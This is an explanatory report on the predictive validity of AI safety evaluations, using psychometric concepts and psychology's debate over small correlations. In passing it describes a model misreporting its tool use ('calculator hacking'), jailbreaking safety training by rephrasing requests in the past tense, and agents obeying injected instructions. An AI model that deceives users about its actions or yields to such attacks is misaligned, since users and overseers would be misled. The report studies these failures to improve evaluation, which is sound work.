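# How Well AI Safety Evaluations Predict Behavior in Deployment: Effect Sizes and Predictive Validity

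## What a safety evaluation is asked to predict

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves harmfully or could be made to. Developers run most of these tests before release. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score every model on the same scale. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or automated systems try to get harmful behavior out of the model. A developer who treats a good score as a reason to release a model is predicting, often without writing it down, that the model will behave safely in deployment, when real users give it real tasks.

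AgentHarm tests AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own. The evaluator gives the agent a harmful task, and a second AI model checks the agent's work against the task's criteria. The harm score is the average share of criteria the agent met. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 44 of these tasks on 19 models from 2024 and 2025 and reversed the scale so that 1 is safest. Among the 18 models that also completed two other safety tests, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the safest score, 0.89, and two Mistral models tied for the least safe, 0.24.

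The score of 0.89 does not establish that the model will rarely do harm in use. An agent that tries a task and fails can get the same mark as one that refuses, so a good score may reflect incompetence rather than safety. AgentHarm also covers only harmful requests, so it does not test whether a model deceives a user who asked for something innocent.

Other evaluations test what a model *could* do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model might cause serious harm, design stand-in tasks for each, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer holds back the release or deals with the risk first. If it fails, the developer assumes that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Whether that assumption holds depends on how hard the evaluators tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks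 can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a hacking test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives the standard statement of the problem. It describes an "evaluation gap" in which a model's performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict" how useful or dangerous it will be in practice.

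Bengio and colleagues give three reasons. First, many tests don't measure what their names suggest. For instance, a model can use a shortcut to find the right multiple-choice answer. Second, even a sound score may reveal little about how a model behaves in use. They cite a study in which models trained further to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, testers cannot think of everything. Researchers have bypassed models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

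Benchmarks have gaps in both the uses and the risks they cover. People increasingly use models for long conversations and multi-step work, but 143 of the benchmarks surveyed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), or 68%, consist of isolated single exchanges. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

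OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 involving limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

"Does not reliably predict" could describe a worthless test or one that is right two times in three. Bengio and colleagues also drew only on evidence published before December 2025, so they did not cover OpenAI's 2026 comparison of pre-release forecasts with live traffic. Making the claim precise requires specifying what outcome the test should predict, how to express the strength of the link, and which of several different predictions the developer needs.

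### What counts as behavior in deployment

Psychologists call the outcome that a test should predict the *criterion*. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an example from hiring. An employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. For a safety evaluation of an AI model, at least three outcomes could serve as the criterion.

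The most direct measure of behavior in deployment is the share of real conversations in which a grader finds a given misbehavior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. An AI grader checked the model's last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehavior. One of these is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The grader found it 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations in GPT-5.4's traffic. This kind of measure includes misbehavior that no user noticed, but it is limited by the grader's errors and by the sample, which here left out business accounts, traffic from outside software and conversations with attached files.

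User complaints are easier to collect but harder to interpret. They only reveal problems that users notice and choose to report, so they miss successful deception, and they may include objections to proper refusals.

Publicly reported incidents are even more selective, since somebody has to learn of the harm, trace it to the model and publish it. They can include severe events too rare to show up in a sample of chats, but they usually can't be converted into a rate because the total number of uses is missing. Bengio and colleagues note that limited incident reporting and monitoring also make it hard to tell how well current safety practices work.

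A test could predict one of these outcomes and miss the others, so the claim that it predicts deployment behavior is incomplete without a stated criterion. The criterion measure can also be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learning that the psychiatrist rated an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If the test disagrees with that rating, the error may be in the rating. Conversely, if the same AI grader scores both the test and the live traffic and misses the same subtle deception in both, the two measured rates will agree but both will be too low.

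### Terms for the strength of a test

*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts a criterion measured later. The block test has it if workers who score well this month turn out to be better workers next year.

*Construct validity* is whether a test measures what people say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a test that correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. One can use the test to predict sweaty palms without a theory of what it measures, but calling it a measure of "anxiety proneness" requires further evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Claims about what AI benchmarks measure also need such evidence. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one number that readers commonly take for a model's safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether one of the five, HarmBench, measures a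 single tendency to decline harmful requests. Several underlying dimensions predicted the models' held-out responses far better than one did.

*Convergent evidence* is agreement between different tests meant to measure the same thing. Wang and colleagues found it between AgentHarm and a test of whether models resist "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around safeguards. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement suggests that they measure that trait, but it does not establish that either score predicts harm in deployment.

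*Incremental validity* is how much a test improves a prediction made without it. Hunsley and Meyer (2003) trace the idea to the psychologist Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that an applied test must improve on predictions from information already easy to get. An entrance exam that predicts college grades but adds nothing to a prediction from school grades has predictive validity but no incremental validity. For a new AI model, the easy forecast is that it will misbehave as often as its predecessor did. A safety evaluation can correlate strongly with later behavior without improving on that forecast.

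Under all these definitions, a score is valid only for a particular use. AgentHarm, for example, might be good for spotting agents that readily help criminals but bad for choosing a customer-service bot. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out that safety scores already inform decisions to release models, though researchers have barely begun to gather the convergent and predictive evidence that psychologists would require for such uses.

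An *effect size* measures how strong a relation or difference is. It differs from statistical significance, which concerns whether chance could easily have produced the result. For example, a trial with 100,000 patients can show beyond reasonable doubt that a drug lowers blood pressure by an amount too small to help anyone.

The most common effect size in this report is the *correlation*, *r*, which ranges from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. Adults' heights and weights are positively correlated because taller people tend to be heavier, with many exceptions. An *r* of 0 means there is no straight-line relation. Psychologists disagree about which correlations count as "small" or "large".

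*Rank correlation*, ρ (rho), does the same for orderings. With no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of things ranked and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If five models rank the same on a test as in live traffic, except that the top two change places, then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. Although that is close to perfect, a developer who used the test to pick the safest model would pick the wrong one.

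ρ is also unstable when it is calculated from few models. Wang and colleagues first found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. ρ was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18.

The *base rate* is how common an outcome is before any test result is known. If it rains on nine days in ten, a forecaster who always says "rain" will be right 90% of the time but have no skill. R-Judge has a similar problem because 52.7% of its 571 records are labeled "unsafe". Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored had a lower F1, although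 all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

### Four questions inside "does the test predict?"

Someone who asks whether a safety test predicts behavior in deployment may be asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ a good deal.

A safety evaluation may be asked to predict **which behaviors will be common and which rare**. This is probably the easiest prediction to make, because misbehavior rates can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so even a rough forecast will put them in about the right order. Williams and colleagues forecast rates for 60 combinations of behavior and release using deployment simulation, in which the new model answers real past conversations. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the rate by the same factor.

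Even with a figure like that, a test can still be wrong about **which of several models is safer**. Suppose model A is rude in 100 of every 100,000 conversations and invents a source in 1, while model B does each twice as often. A test predicts 200 and 2 for A, and 100 and 1 for B. Each prediction is off by only a factor of two, and the correlation across the four pairs, again on a logarithmic scale, is 0.96. But the test ranks B as safer on both behaviors, when A is actually safer on both.

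Real comparisons between models seem harder. When Williams and colleagues ran their method on WildChat, a public collection of older chats, it picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The effect is statistically significant (p = 0.0025) but modest. It is also not directly comparable with the 0.91, because most of the data behind that figure was recent traffic, which is a better basis for forecasts than older chats. The choice of test also matters. Llama-3.1-8B, the safest model on AgentHarm, came 17th of 18 on InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent resists malicious instructions planted in the material it reads.

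A developer about to replace one model with another often wants to know only **whether the next release will be better or worse** on a given behavior. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which consist of real prompts that had previously led to misbehavior, predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Deployment simulation was correct 92% of the time on the same behaviors. Both figures cover only behaviors whose rate in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows before release which behaviors those will be.

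None of these numbers can be used to predict which conversation will go wrong. An insurer can forecast the number of house fires in a city next year quite well without knowing which houses will burn. Identifying a particular conversation requires information about that conversation, and when failures are rare, warnings based on even good information can be mostly wrong. At a rate of 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, a warning signal that caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of other conversations would flag about 32 real cases and about 1,000 others in every 100,000 conversations, so about 97% of its warnings would be false.

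## Psychology's debate over small correlations

Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about how useful tests are when they predict behavior only weakly. Some think a correlation of .20 or .30 is too small to act on. Others think that is about as well as anyone can usually predict human behavior, and that even a correlation of .05 can matter when its effects accumulate over time. They disagree partly about the arithmetic and partly about the purpose of prediction.

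### Cohen's labels

The usual labels for a correlation are small (.10), medium (.30) and large (.50). The statistician Jacob Cohen, who invented them, explained his choice in *A Power Primer* (1992). He wanted a medium effect to be "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", a small effect to be noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large effect to be as far above medium as small was below it. He admitted that he had set the values subjectively.

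Cohen needed the labels to work out how many people a study must include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs 783 people if the true correlation is .10, 85 if it is .30 and 28 if it is .50. Researchers have to assume an effect size before they have any data, and the labels gave them default values.

Researchers then began using the labels to judge finished results. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* (Panzarella et al., 2021) points out that Cohen's 1988 handbook, which has almost 200,000 citations, recommends them only where "no better basis" exists. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) reports that Cohen later told friends he regretted suggesting them at all.

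One remedy is to base the guidelines on data instead of Cohen's impressions. In *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers*, Gignac and Szodorai (2016) collected 708 correlations from meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The average was .19. A quarter of the correlations fell below .11 and a quarter above .29, so they proposed calling .10 small, .20 typical and .30 relatively large.

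Panzarella and colleagues also reject judging a result by its rank among published results. The rank doesn't show whether the result matters, and it is unreliable because journals prefer statistically significant findings, which tend to be inflated. They cite a reading program for poor schools that had a very large effect by Cohen's labels, although the pupils' academic performance had not meaningfully improved.

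### "Less than 10 percent"

The labels mattered more because psychologists were arguing over how strongly personality traits correlate with behavior. Mischel (1968) argued that measures of traits rarely correlate above about .30 with what people do, and that a correlation of that size "accounts for less than 10 percent of the relevant variance". Another psychologist, Richard Nisbett, later raised the limit to .40. If either figure was right, people's behavior seemed to depend on their situation and hardly at all on their character.

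Defenders of personality research replied that a fuller review of the evidence would give a higher figure. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* calls this claim difficult to prove or disprove. Funder and Ozer gave a better answer in 1983 by calculating correlations for three famous lines of research on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The correlations were between .36 and .42. Psychologists did not consider these effects negligible, so it was hard to dismiss trait effects of about the same size.

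The "10 percent" comes from squaring the correlation (.30 × .30 = .09). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and *r*² is the share of it that a straight-line prediction accounts for. Funder and Ozer think *r*² is a misleading way to judge the size of an effect, and they use an example from the statistician Richard Darlington to show why.

A player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The total payoff correlates .447 with the nickel's result and .894 with the dime's, a ratio of 1 to 2 that matches the coins' values. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as much. The standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the mean) is 2.5 cents for the nickel's payoff and 5 cents for the dime's. Squaring turns these into 6.25 and 25, which are in squared cents rather than the cents the player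 receives.

Squared correlations do conveniently add up to 100%, and Funder and Ozer grant that *r*² has some use as a measure of how well a statistical model fits. Mischel's complaint also holds when accuracy is measured by prediction error. With a correlation of .30, the typical error in predicting one person's behavior is √(1 − .09) = .95 of what it would be without the test. The test therefore removes about 5% of the error, which someone who has to forecast a single act by a single person can reasonably find disappointing.

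### A more generous scale, with a condition

Funder and Ozer offered new labels for effect sizes, "somewhat tongue-in-cheek, but not entirely". Their cut-offs mostly match those of Gignac and Szodorai, but their labels are more favorable.

| *r* | Cohen | Gignac and Szodorai | Funder and Ozer |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | | | very small for single events, but possibly consequential before long |
| .10 | small | small | small for single events, but possibly more consequential in time |
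| .20 | | typical | medium, and of some use even in the short run |
| .30 | medium | relatively large | large, and possibly powerful in the short and long run |
| .40 | | | very large, and probably a gross overestimate |
| .50 | large | | |

They defend the scale partly with everyday comparisons. The correlation between taking an antihistamine and getting relief from a runny nose is about .11, and the correlation between taking ibuprofen or a similar drug and getting relief from pain is .14. Adults' heights and weights correlate at .44, and readers should be suspicious of a psychological study that reports a correlation that strong. Two well-known experiments, each with 30 people, reported that unscrambling words associated with old age made people walk more slowly. The effects were equivalent to correlations of .48 and .38, and later attempts to reproduce them have largely failed.

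The scale applies only to correlations that researchers have estimated reliably, which takes a lot of data when the correlation is small. Funder and Ozer write that about 1,500 people are needed for the 95% confidence interval around an *r* of .05 to exclude zero, and that 400 are not quite enough for an *r* of .10. The standard formula does exclude zero in the second case, though barely. It gives an interval from about .002 to .20, which is still compatible with almost no relation. Small effects are also easier to produce by accident. For instance, an experimenter who unconsciously encourages the expected answer could create a correlation of .08 where no real relation exists.

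### Sixty-five against thirty-five

Since few people can picture a correlation, Rosenthal and Rubin (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, proposed turning it into a table of successes and failures. In this *binomial effect size display*, the success rate is 50 + 100*r*/2 percent in one group and 50 − 100*r*/2 percent in the other. For *r* = .30:

| | Success | Failure | Total |
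|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Untreated | 35 | 65 | 100 |

A treatment that "explains 9% of the variance" in survival raises the survival rate from 35% to 65%. Predicting that treated patients will survive and untreated patients will die would be right almost twice as often as wrong. These figures look much more impressive than Mischel's "less than 10 percent", though they describe the same correlation.

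The binomial effect size display makes the effect look too impressive in many real cases. It assumes that half of the people are in each group and that half of all outcomes are successes. Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, call this 50% base rate artificial. One critic they cite calls the exercise "terribly misleading" because readers may mistake the invented percentages for data.

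The binomial effect size display can greatly overstate a benefit, as it does for aspirin and heart attacks. The correlation is about .03, which the display converts to rates of 51.5% and 48.5%, a gap of 3 percentage points. According to Funder and Ozer, the actual benefit was 85 fewer heart attacks in a sample of 10,845 people, or 0.8 points. The display assumes an overall rate of 50%, but heart attacks were much rarer, which left less room for a difference. Rosenthal conceded that when an outcome is very rare or very common, researchers should report the ratio of the two risks or the difference between them.

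A less well-known problem arises when the score and the outcome are both continuous and someone splits each at the middle to fill in the table. Funder and Ozer note that dividing by 3 then gives a better approximation than dividing by 2, so an *r* of .30 becomes 60 against 40.

The display is still useful where only a correlation is available, as in many meta-analyses. Randolph and Edmondson recall an audience that did not understand an after-school program's effect size until it saw the percentages. But the table's percentages are hypothetical because they assume even odds, and a reader who wants the actual percentages needs the real base rate.

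### How a small effect adds up

The psychologist Robert Abelson was arguing with a colleague about luck in sports when he decided to calculate how much of a baseball player's success is due to skill. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, took one turn at bat and scored it 1 for a hit and 0 for an out. He assumed that major-league players get a hit 27% of the time on average, and that their true averages have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The share of variance due to skill is then

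.025² / (.27 × .73) = .0032,

or about a third of 1%. The square root gives a correlation of .056. Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to guess the percentage, and the median of their 61 answers was 25%, about 75 times too high.

Teams have good reason to pay millions of dollars more for a good hitter than for a poor one, because skill predicts a season's results well even though it predicts a single at-bat very poorly. A regular player bats about 550 times in a season, and over that many attempts the luck largely averages out while the differences in skill stay the same size. Putting Abelson's figures into the same formula, but dividing the variance due to luck by 550, gives a correlation of about .80 between a player's true ability and his season average.

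In an unpublished 1986 reply, the statistician James Hanley was unimpressed by the paradox. He argued that a single yes-or-no event is bound to be hard to predict, and that Abelson's question may have led his colleagues to think about players' abilities in general. That seems right, but it supports Abelson's practical point that judging a predictor by single yes-or-no events gives a tiny effect size, however much the predictor matters over time.

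Seymour Epstein found something similar in ordinary behavior. In a 1979 study that Funder and Ozer describe, he averaged people's behavior over 14 days and used it to predict their average over another 14 days. The correlations were between .80 and .90, far above Mischel's ceiling. Epstein concluded that psychologists should try to predict a person's behavior over a few weeks and not expect to predict it on a given day.

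These numbers are weaker evidence against Mischel than they seem. Epstein predicted behavior from earlier behavior of the same kind, whereas Mischel was mostly concerned with predicting it from trait tests. Averaging reduces the noise in both measures, but collecting more days of behavior won't fix a questionnaire that measures something other than the trait that drives the behavior.

Abelson himself expected no gain where a variable is already a summary, such as an overall personality score, because there are no separate episodes left to add up. Funder and Ozer list cases in which repeated effects do not accumulate. People get used to a repeated stimulus and stop responding to it, and bodies and moods tend to return to their usual level after a disturbance. Even then, they argue, the consequences may accumulate though the effect does not. For example, a worker who comes home tired may recover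 every night but still quarrel slightly more often for two years.

### Who has to prove that a small effect matters?

By 2022, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow were calling small effects "the indispensable foundation for a cumulative psychological science". They compared psychology with genetics, where a trait such as height depends on thousands of genes, each with a very small effect. If behavior also has many causes, then most accurate estimates of any one cause's effect will be small, and a field that demands large effects will get exaggerated estimates. They added that small effects can become important over time or across a population.

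Much of this is hard to dispute. In a replication project that Funder and Ozer cite, even the findings that replicated were about half their original size, so a modest correlation from a large sample deserves more trust than a striking one from a small sample. The argument from scale also has real examples. If a national anti-smoking campaign persuades only a tiny fraction of its audience, many people still quit.

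Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, accept that behavior has many causes but reject most of the conclusions Götz and colleagues draw from this. Geneticists have a finite list of genes that they can measure accurately, but psychologists have no comparable list of causes, and many of their scales are too crude to tell a small effect from measurement error. In a large enough data set, nearly everything also correlates a little with everything else. Researchers call these background correlations "crud", and in some areas they may reach .10. A correlation of .08 may therefore persist as more data are collected, yet provide no evidence about the theory being tested.

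They also dispute the lesson people draw from the aspirin figure. A bulletproof vest has a very small effect on the risk of death in a sample that includes millions of people who are never shot at, but a large effect among people who are shot. The aspirin figure is likewise tiny because most people in the sample would never have had a heart attack anyway. Psychologists seldom include so many people who couldn't benefit. They usually test a treatment for depression on depressed people, so a small effect may mean that the treatment does little for them.

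In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues checked how other researchers were using the defense. Of the 48 papers that had cited Götz and colleagues by February 2022, 31 did so to justify the importance of an effect. None of the citing papers considered any argument against the importance of its observed effect.

Anvari and colleagues want anyone who claims that a small effect will become important outside the study to explain how it will grow and what might work against it, in enough detail that others can check. In the United States, for example, research on middle-class couples had supported the methods used in marriage programs. When the programs were offered to poorer couples at eight sites, one site had good results, six had no effect and one had bad results, although an argument from scale alone would have predicted a large national benefit. Anvari and colleagues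 suggest that the poorer couples did not always give the quality of their marriage as high a priority as the programs' designers had assumed.

Skeptics who call an effect too small to matter must likewise explain why it won't accumulate or spread. Primbs and colleagues add that the verdict should depend on costs, since a cheap pill that saves many lives is worth giving out at *r* = .03. This position seems the most defensible in the exchange, but it provides no general answer, and researchers who can't afford to study long-term consequences will often be left with an argument they can't test.

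### The Implicit Association Test

The dispute has been most public over the Implicit Association Test, or IAT. In the race version, people sort faces and words as fast as they can by pressing keys. Someone who is quicker when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words is scored as preferring White people. The test's supporters believe it reveals attitudes that people can't or won't report.

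A 2009 meta-analysis by Greenwald, Poehlman, Uhlmann and Banaji found an average correlation of .236 between race Implicit Association Tests (IATs) and measures of discriminatory behavior. For people's own reports of their attitudes, the average correlation was only .117. In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues estimated the IAT's correlation at .148 and concluded that the test gives little insight into "who will discriminate against whom".

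Most of the gap came from decisions about which correlations to count. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) compared the two data sets and found that the 2009 review had included only relations that researchers had some reason to expect, while Oswald and colleagues had included any outcome that arguably measured discrimination. In 33 cases, the outcome was behavior toward a White person or a judgment about one, and the average correlation was −.02. When Greenwald and colleagues applied the 2009 rules to the newer data, the average correlation for race rose to .204.

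Both policies are reasonable, as Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge. A correlation that appears only where the theory expects one is evidence for the theory. But the original papers had left out 20 of those 33 near-zero results, and a review that counts only expected relations can't show how many others were near zero. The choice of criterion also made a difference within Oswald and colleagues' data. The correlation was .22 when the outcome was the difference between how people treated Black and White persons, which is closest to what most people mean by discrimination.

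Greenwald and colleagues then argued that effects of either size were large enough to matter to society, because a slight bias can affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly. A Black applicant who meets slightly biased interviewers throughout a career could lose a good deal, even if nobody could detect the effect in any single interview.

Oswald and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015) that every analysis, including their opponents', found that IAT scores were poor predictors, and that the societal significance of such small effects was unknown. Primbs and colleagues make the sharper objection that IAT researchers have neither shown that these effects accumulate nor specified how they would.

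Critics also question the IAT score itself. *Do IAT Scores Explain Racial Gaps* (2019) describes what the IAT measures as "muddled". According to the blog Replication Index, much of the variation in scores is measurement error, and self-reports often predict behavior better than whatever the IAT adds to them. The claim about self-reports concerns incremental validity and conflicts with the 2009 comparison, in which the IAT did better than self-reports.

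To some extent the two camps are answering different questions. Suppose that half of all potential jurors would discriminate, and that a court used the test to exclude the half with the higher scores. At *r* = .148, about 43 of every 100 people it excluded would not have discriminated. Oswald and colleagues are right that this is a bad way to pick out individuals. The bias behind the scores could still do a lot of harm across a country, but a correlation isn't enough to show that it does. That would also take evidence that the bias causes the behavior and that its effects add up instead of canceling out. Greenwald and colleagues mostly assume both when they argue for large effects on society.

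### From people to a model with millions of users

The argument from scale is easier to make for an AI model than for the IAT. Suppose one candidate model misbehaves in 30 of every 100,000 conversations and another in 40. No user would notice the difference, but over 100 million conversations it adds up to 10,000 cases. Each case is already a failure, so the argument doesn't need a theory of how small biases build up in a person's life. Anvari and colleagues' question about counteracting forces still applies, because a developer may fix the fault within a week, or people who find a way to trigger it may share the method.

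However, that argument is a reason to care about small differences between models, not to trust a weak test to find them. Abelson's batter gets 550 tries, and bad luck on one doesn't affect the next. A developer chooses a model to release perhaps a few times a year. The forecasts from older chats picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, so over a hundred such choices they would produce about 14 more good ones than a coin flip. Any single choice would still have more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and a wrong choice would affect every user at once. A larger user base increases the harm from that mistake without giving the developer more choices over which to average out errors.

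Epstein's result carries over better, but with the same restriction as before. A developer can measure a model's average behavior very precisely by running it through thousands of test conversations, which a psychologist can't do with a person. How well that average predicts behavior in deployment depends on how closely the test resembles real use. Running AgentHarm a thousand times, for example, would only give a very precise estimate of how a model handles harmful requests.

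Funder and Ozer's condition is harder to meet for models than for people, because a correlation *across models* has only as many data points as there are models, however many conversations researchers collect. The comparison of AgentHarm with other safety tests used 18 models. With a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about .47 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. That is above the point at which Funder and Ozer start to suspect an overestimate, although their suspicion is based on experience with human subjects and may not apply to models.

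The effect-size labels all come from studies of people, and they carry over to AI least well, particularly for rare failures. Calculator hacking, for example, occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. A warning signal that flagged half of all conversations and caught every case would correlate with the misbehavior at only .019, which is below "very small" on even the most generous scale. Yet it would let a reviewer skip half of the conversations without missing a case.

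## Why a correlation can misstate how useful an evaluation is

Two research teams could check the same safety test against behavior in deployment and report correlations of .50 and .20 without either making a mistake. The correlation depends not only on the test but also on how noisy the study's measurements were, which models the team could observe, how many there were, and how often they misbehaved. Most of these conditions make a good test look less predictive than it is, though a few can make a useless test look predictive.

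### Noise in the test and in the outcome

A model rarely gets the same score twice. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, attributes this mainly to the format of the prompt, randomness in the model's output, the grader's judgment, and the choice of test questions. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between models, so a reliability of .7 means that 30% of the variation is noise.

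Noise weakens a correlation because a random error in the test can't predict anything, and nothing can predict a random error in the outcome. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose a test's true correlation with misbehavior in deployment is .50. If the test has a reliability of .7 and the measured misbehavior rate has a reliability of .5, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of .50 × √.35, or about .30. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which covers psychological research on language models, points out that reliability also limits how high a correlation can be. A test with a reliability of .40 should not correlate above √.40, or about .63, even with a perfectly measured outcome.

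Noise in the outcome is easy to overlook. Employers usually judge a hiring test by supervisors' ratings, but two supervisors who rate the same manager agree only moderately. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the average reliability of such ratings at .46. Longer observation reduces the noise when it is random. In an example from the paper, supermarket cashiers' speed in one week correlated .80 with their speed in another, while the average over four weeks had a reliability of .95.

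Misbehavior rates in deployment fluctuate too. Williams and colleagues found that a rate often varied more within a single ChatGPT release than between that release and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those periods. One week's rate could therefore be a poor measure of how a release behaves over its lifetime.

Another problem with safety tests is that good models pass nearly every question. In the AIMS Lab's statistical model, each question provides *P*(1 − *P*) units of information about an AI model that passes it with probability *P*. If the AI models' underlying tendencies have a variance of 1 on the lab's scale, the reliability at a given level of safety is 1 − 1/(total information). For an AI model that passes half of 100 questions, the total information is 25 and the reliability is .96. For one that passes 99% of them, the total is about 1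 and the reliability is about zero. A test can therefore separate bad models from good ones very well but be unable to rank the good ones.

Researchers can also use Spearman's formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to estimate what it would be without noise. Correcting for noise in the outcome makes sense because a developer wants to predict what the model will do, not what an error-prone grader will record. But the developer has to make the decision with the noisy test, and correcting for its noise won't improve that decision. In the example above, correcting for the outcome alone raises the correlation from .30 to .42. Correcting for both raises it to .50, which is the correlation for a noiseless test that the developer doesn't have.

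*Correction for attenuation* notes that a corrected correlation can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. For example, an observed correlation of .50 with reliabilities of .5 and .4 becomes 1.12. The formula assumes that errors in the test are unrelated to errors in the outcome. If one AI grader scores both, its repeated errors can raise the observed correlation. High reliability doesn't rule this out, because a grader that makes the same mistake every time is consistent.

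### Only the models that pass

Height is a poor guide to who will do best in professional basketball, because nearly all the players are tall. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. It affects safety tests because a developer who takes a test seriously won't release models that fail it, and only released models have a record in deployment. Williams and colleagues can check a forecast against live traffic only if OpenAI releases the model, and the forecast may have influenced the decision to release it.

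When the test itself decides which models get through, the correlation among those models is

restricted *r* = *ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)),

where *u* is the standard deviation of scores among released models divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. If the true correlation is .50 and the spread halves, the correlation falls to .25 / .90, or about .28. That takes a harsh cut. With scores on a bell curve, the developer would have to release only the best 27% of candidates. If the developer released the better half, *u* would be .60 and the correlation about .33.

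The loss is much smaller when developers choose models for other reasons, such as price or coding ability. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculate that even when only the top 30% are selected on a measure that correlates .50 with the test, the spread of test scores falls only to .90 of its original value.

Scores can also bunch together because of the test's design. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 AI models that grade other models' answers. Their agreement scores spanned 13.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 60.4 on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on the first and 19th on the second. The benchmarks measure somewhat different things, which probably explains part of the drop, but when scores are close together, a small difference can move a model several places. *What AI Benchmarks Actually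 Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) dropped four of its 56 benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median model on them.

Testing a wide range of models tends to raise the correlation. Desai and colleagues compared 53 models, and the open ones ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That breadth suits a study of what benchmarks measure. But a developer usually has to choose between a few similar candidates, and a test that correlates .50 with misbehavior across widely varying models may predict it much less well among those candidates.

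### A handful of models

A correlation calculated from only a few models is very imprecise. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty is to convert *r* to *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert the two results back to correlations. An *r* of .50 from 11 models has a 95% confidence interval from −.14 to .85, so the evaluation could predict deployment behavior very well or have a weak negative correlation with it. With 50 models the interval would be .26 to .68, and with 200 it would be .39 to .60.

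By the same formula, the correlation of −.64 that Wang and colleagues found among seven models had an interval from roughly −.94 to .22. Because that interval includes zero, it is not very surprising that the apparent trade-off disappeared among 18 models.

A rank correlation based on only a few models can also be high by chance. If two tests were unrelated, five models would still produce a rank correlation of .9 or higher about once in 24 tries. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of .73 among 17 benchmarks, with at least five models in each comparison. That median is more stable than the correlation for any one pair, but a single correlation from five models is weak evidence that two benchmarks are related.

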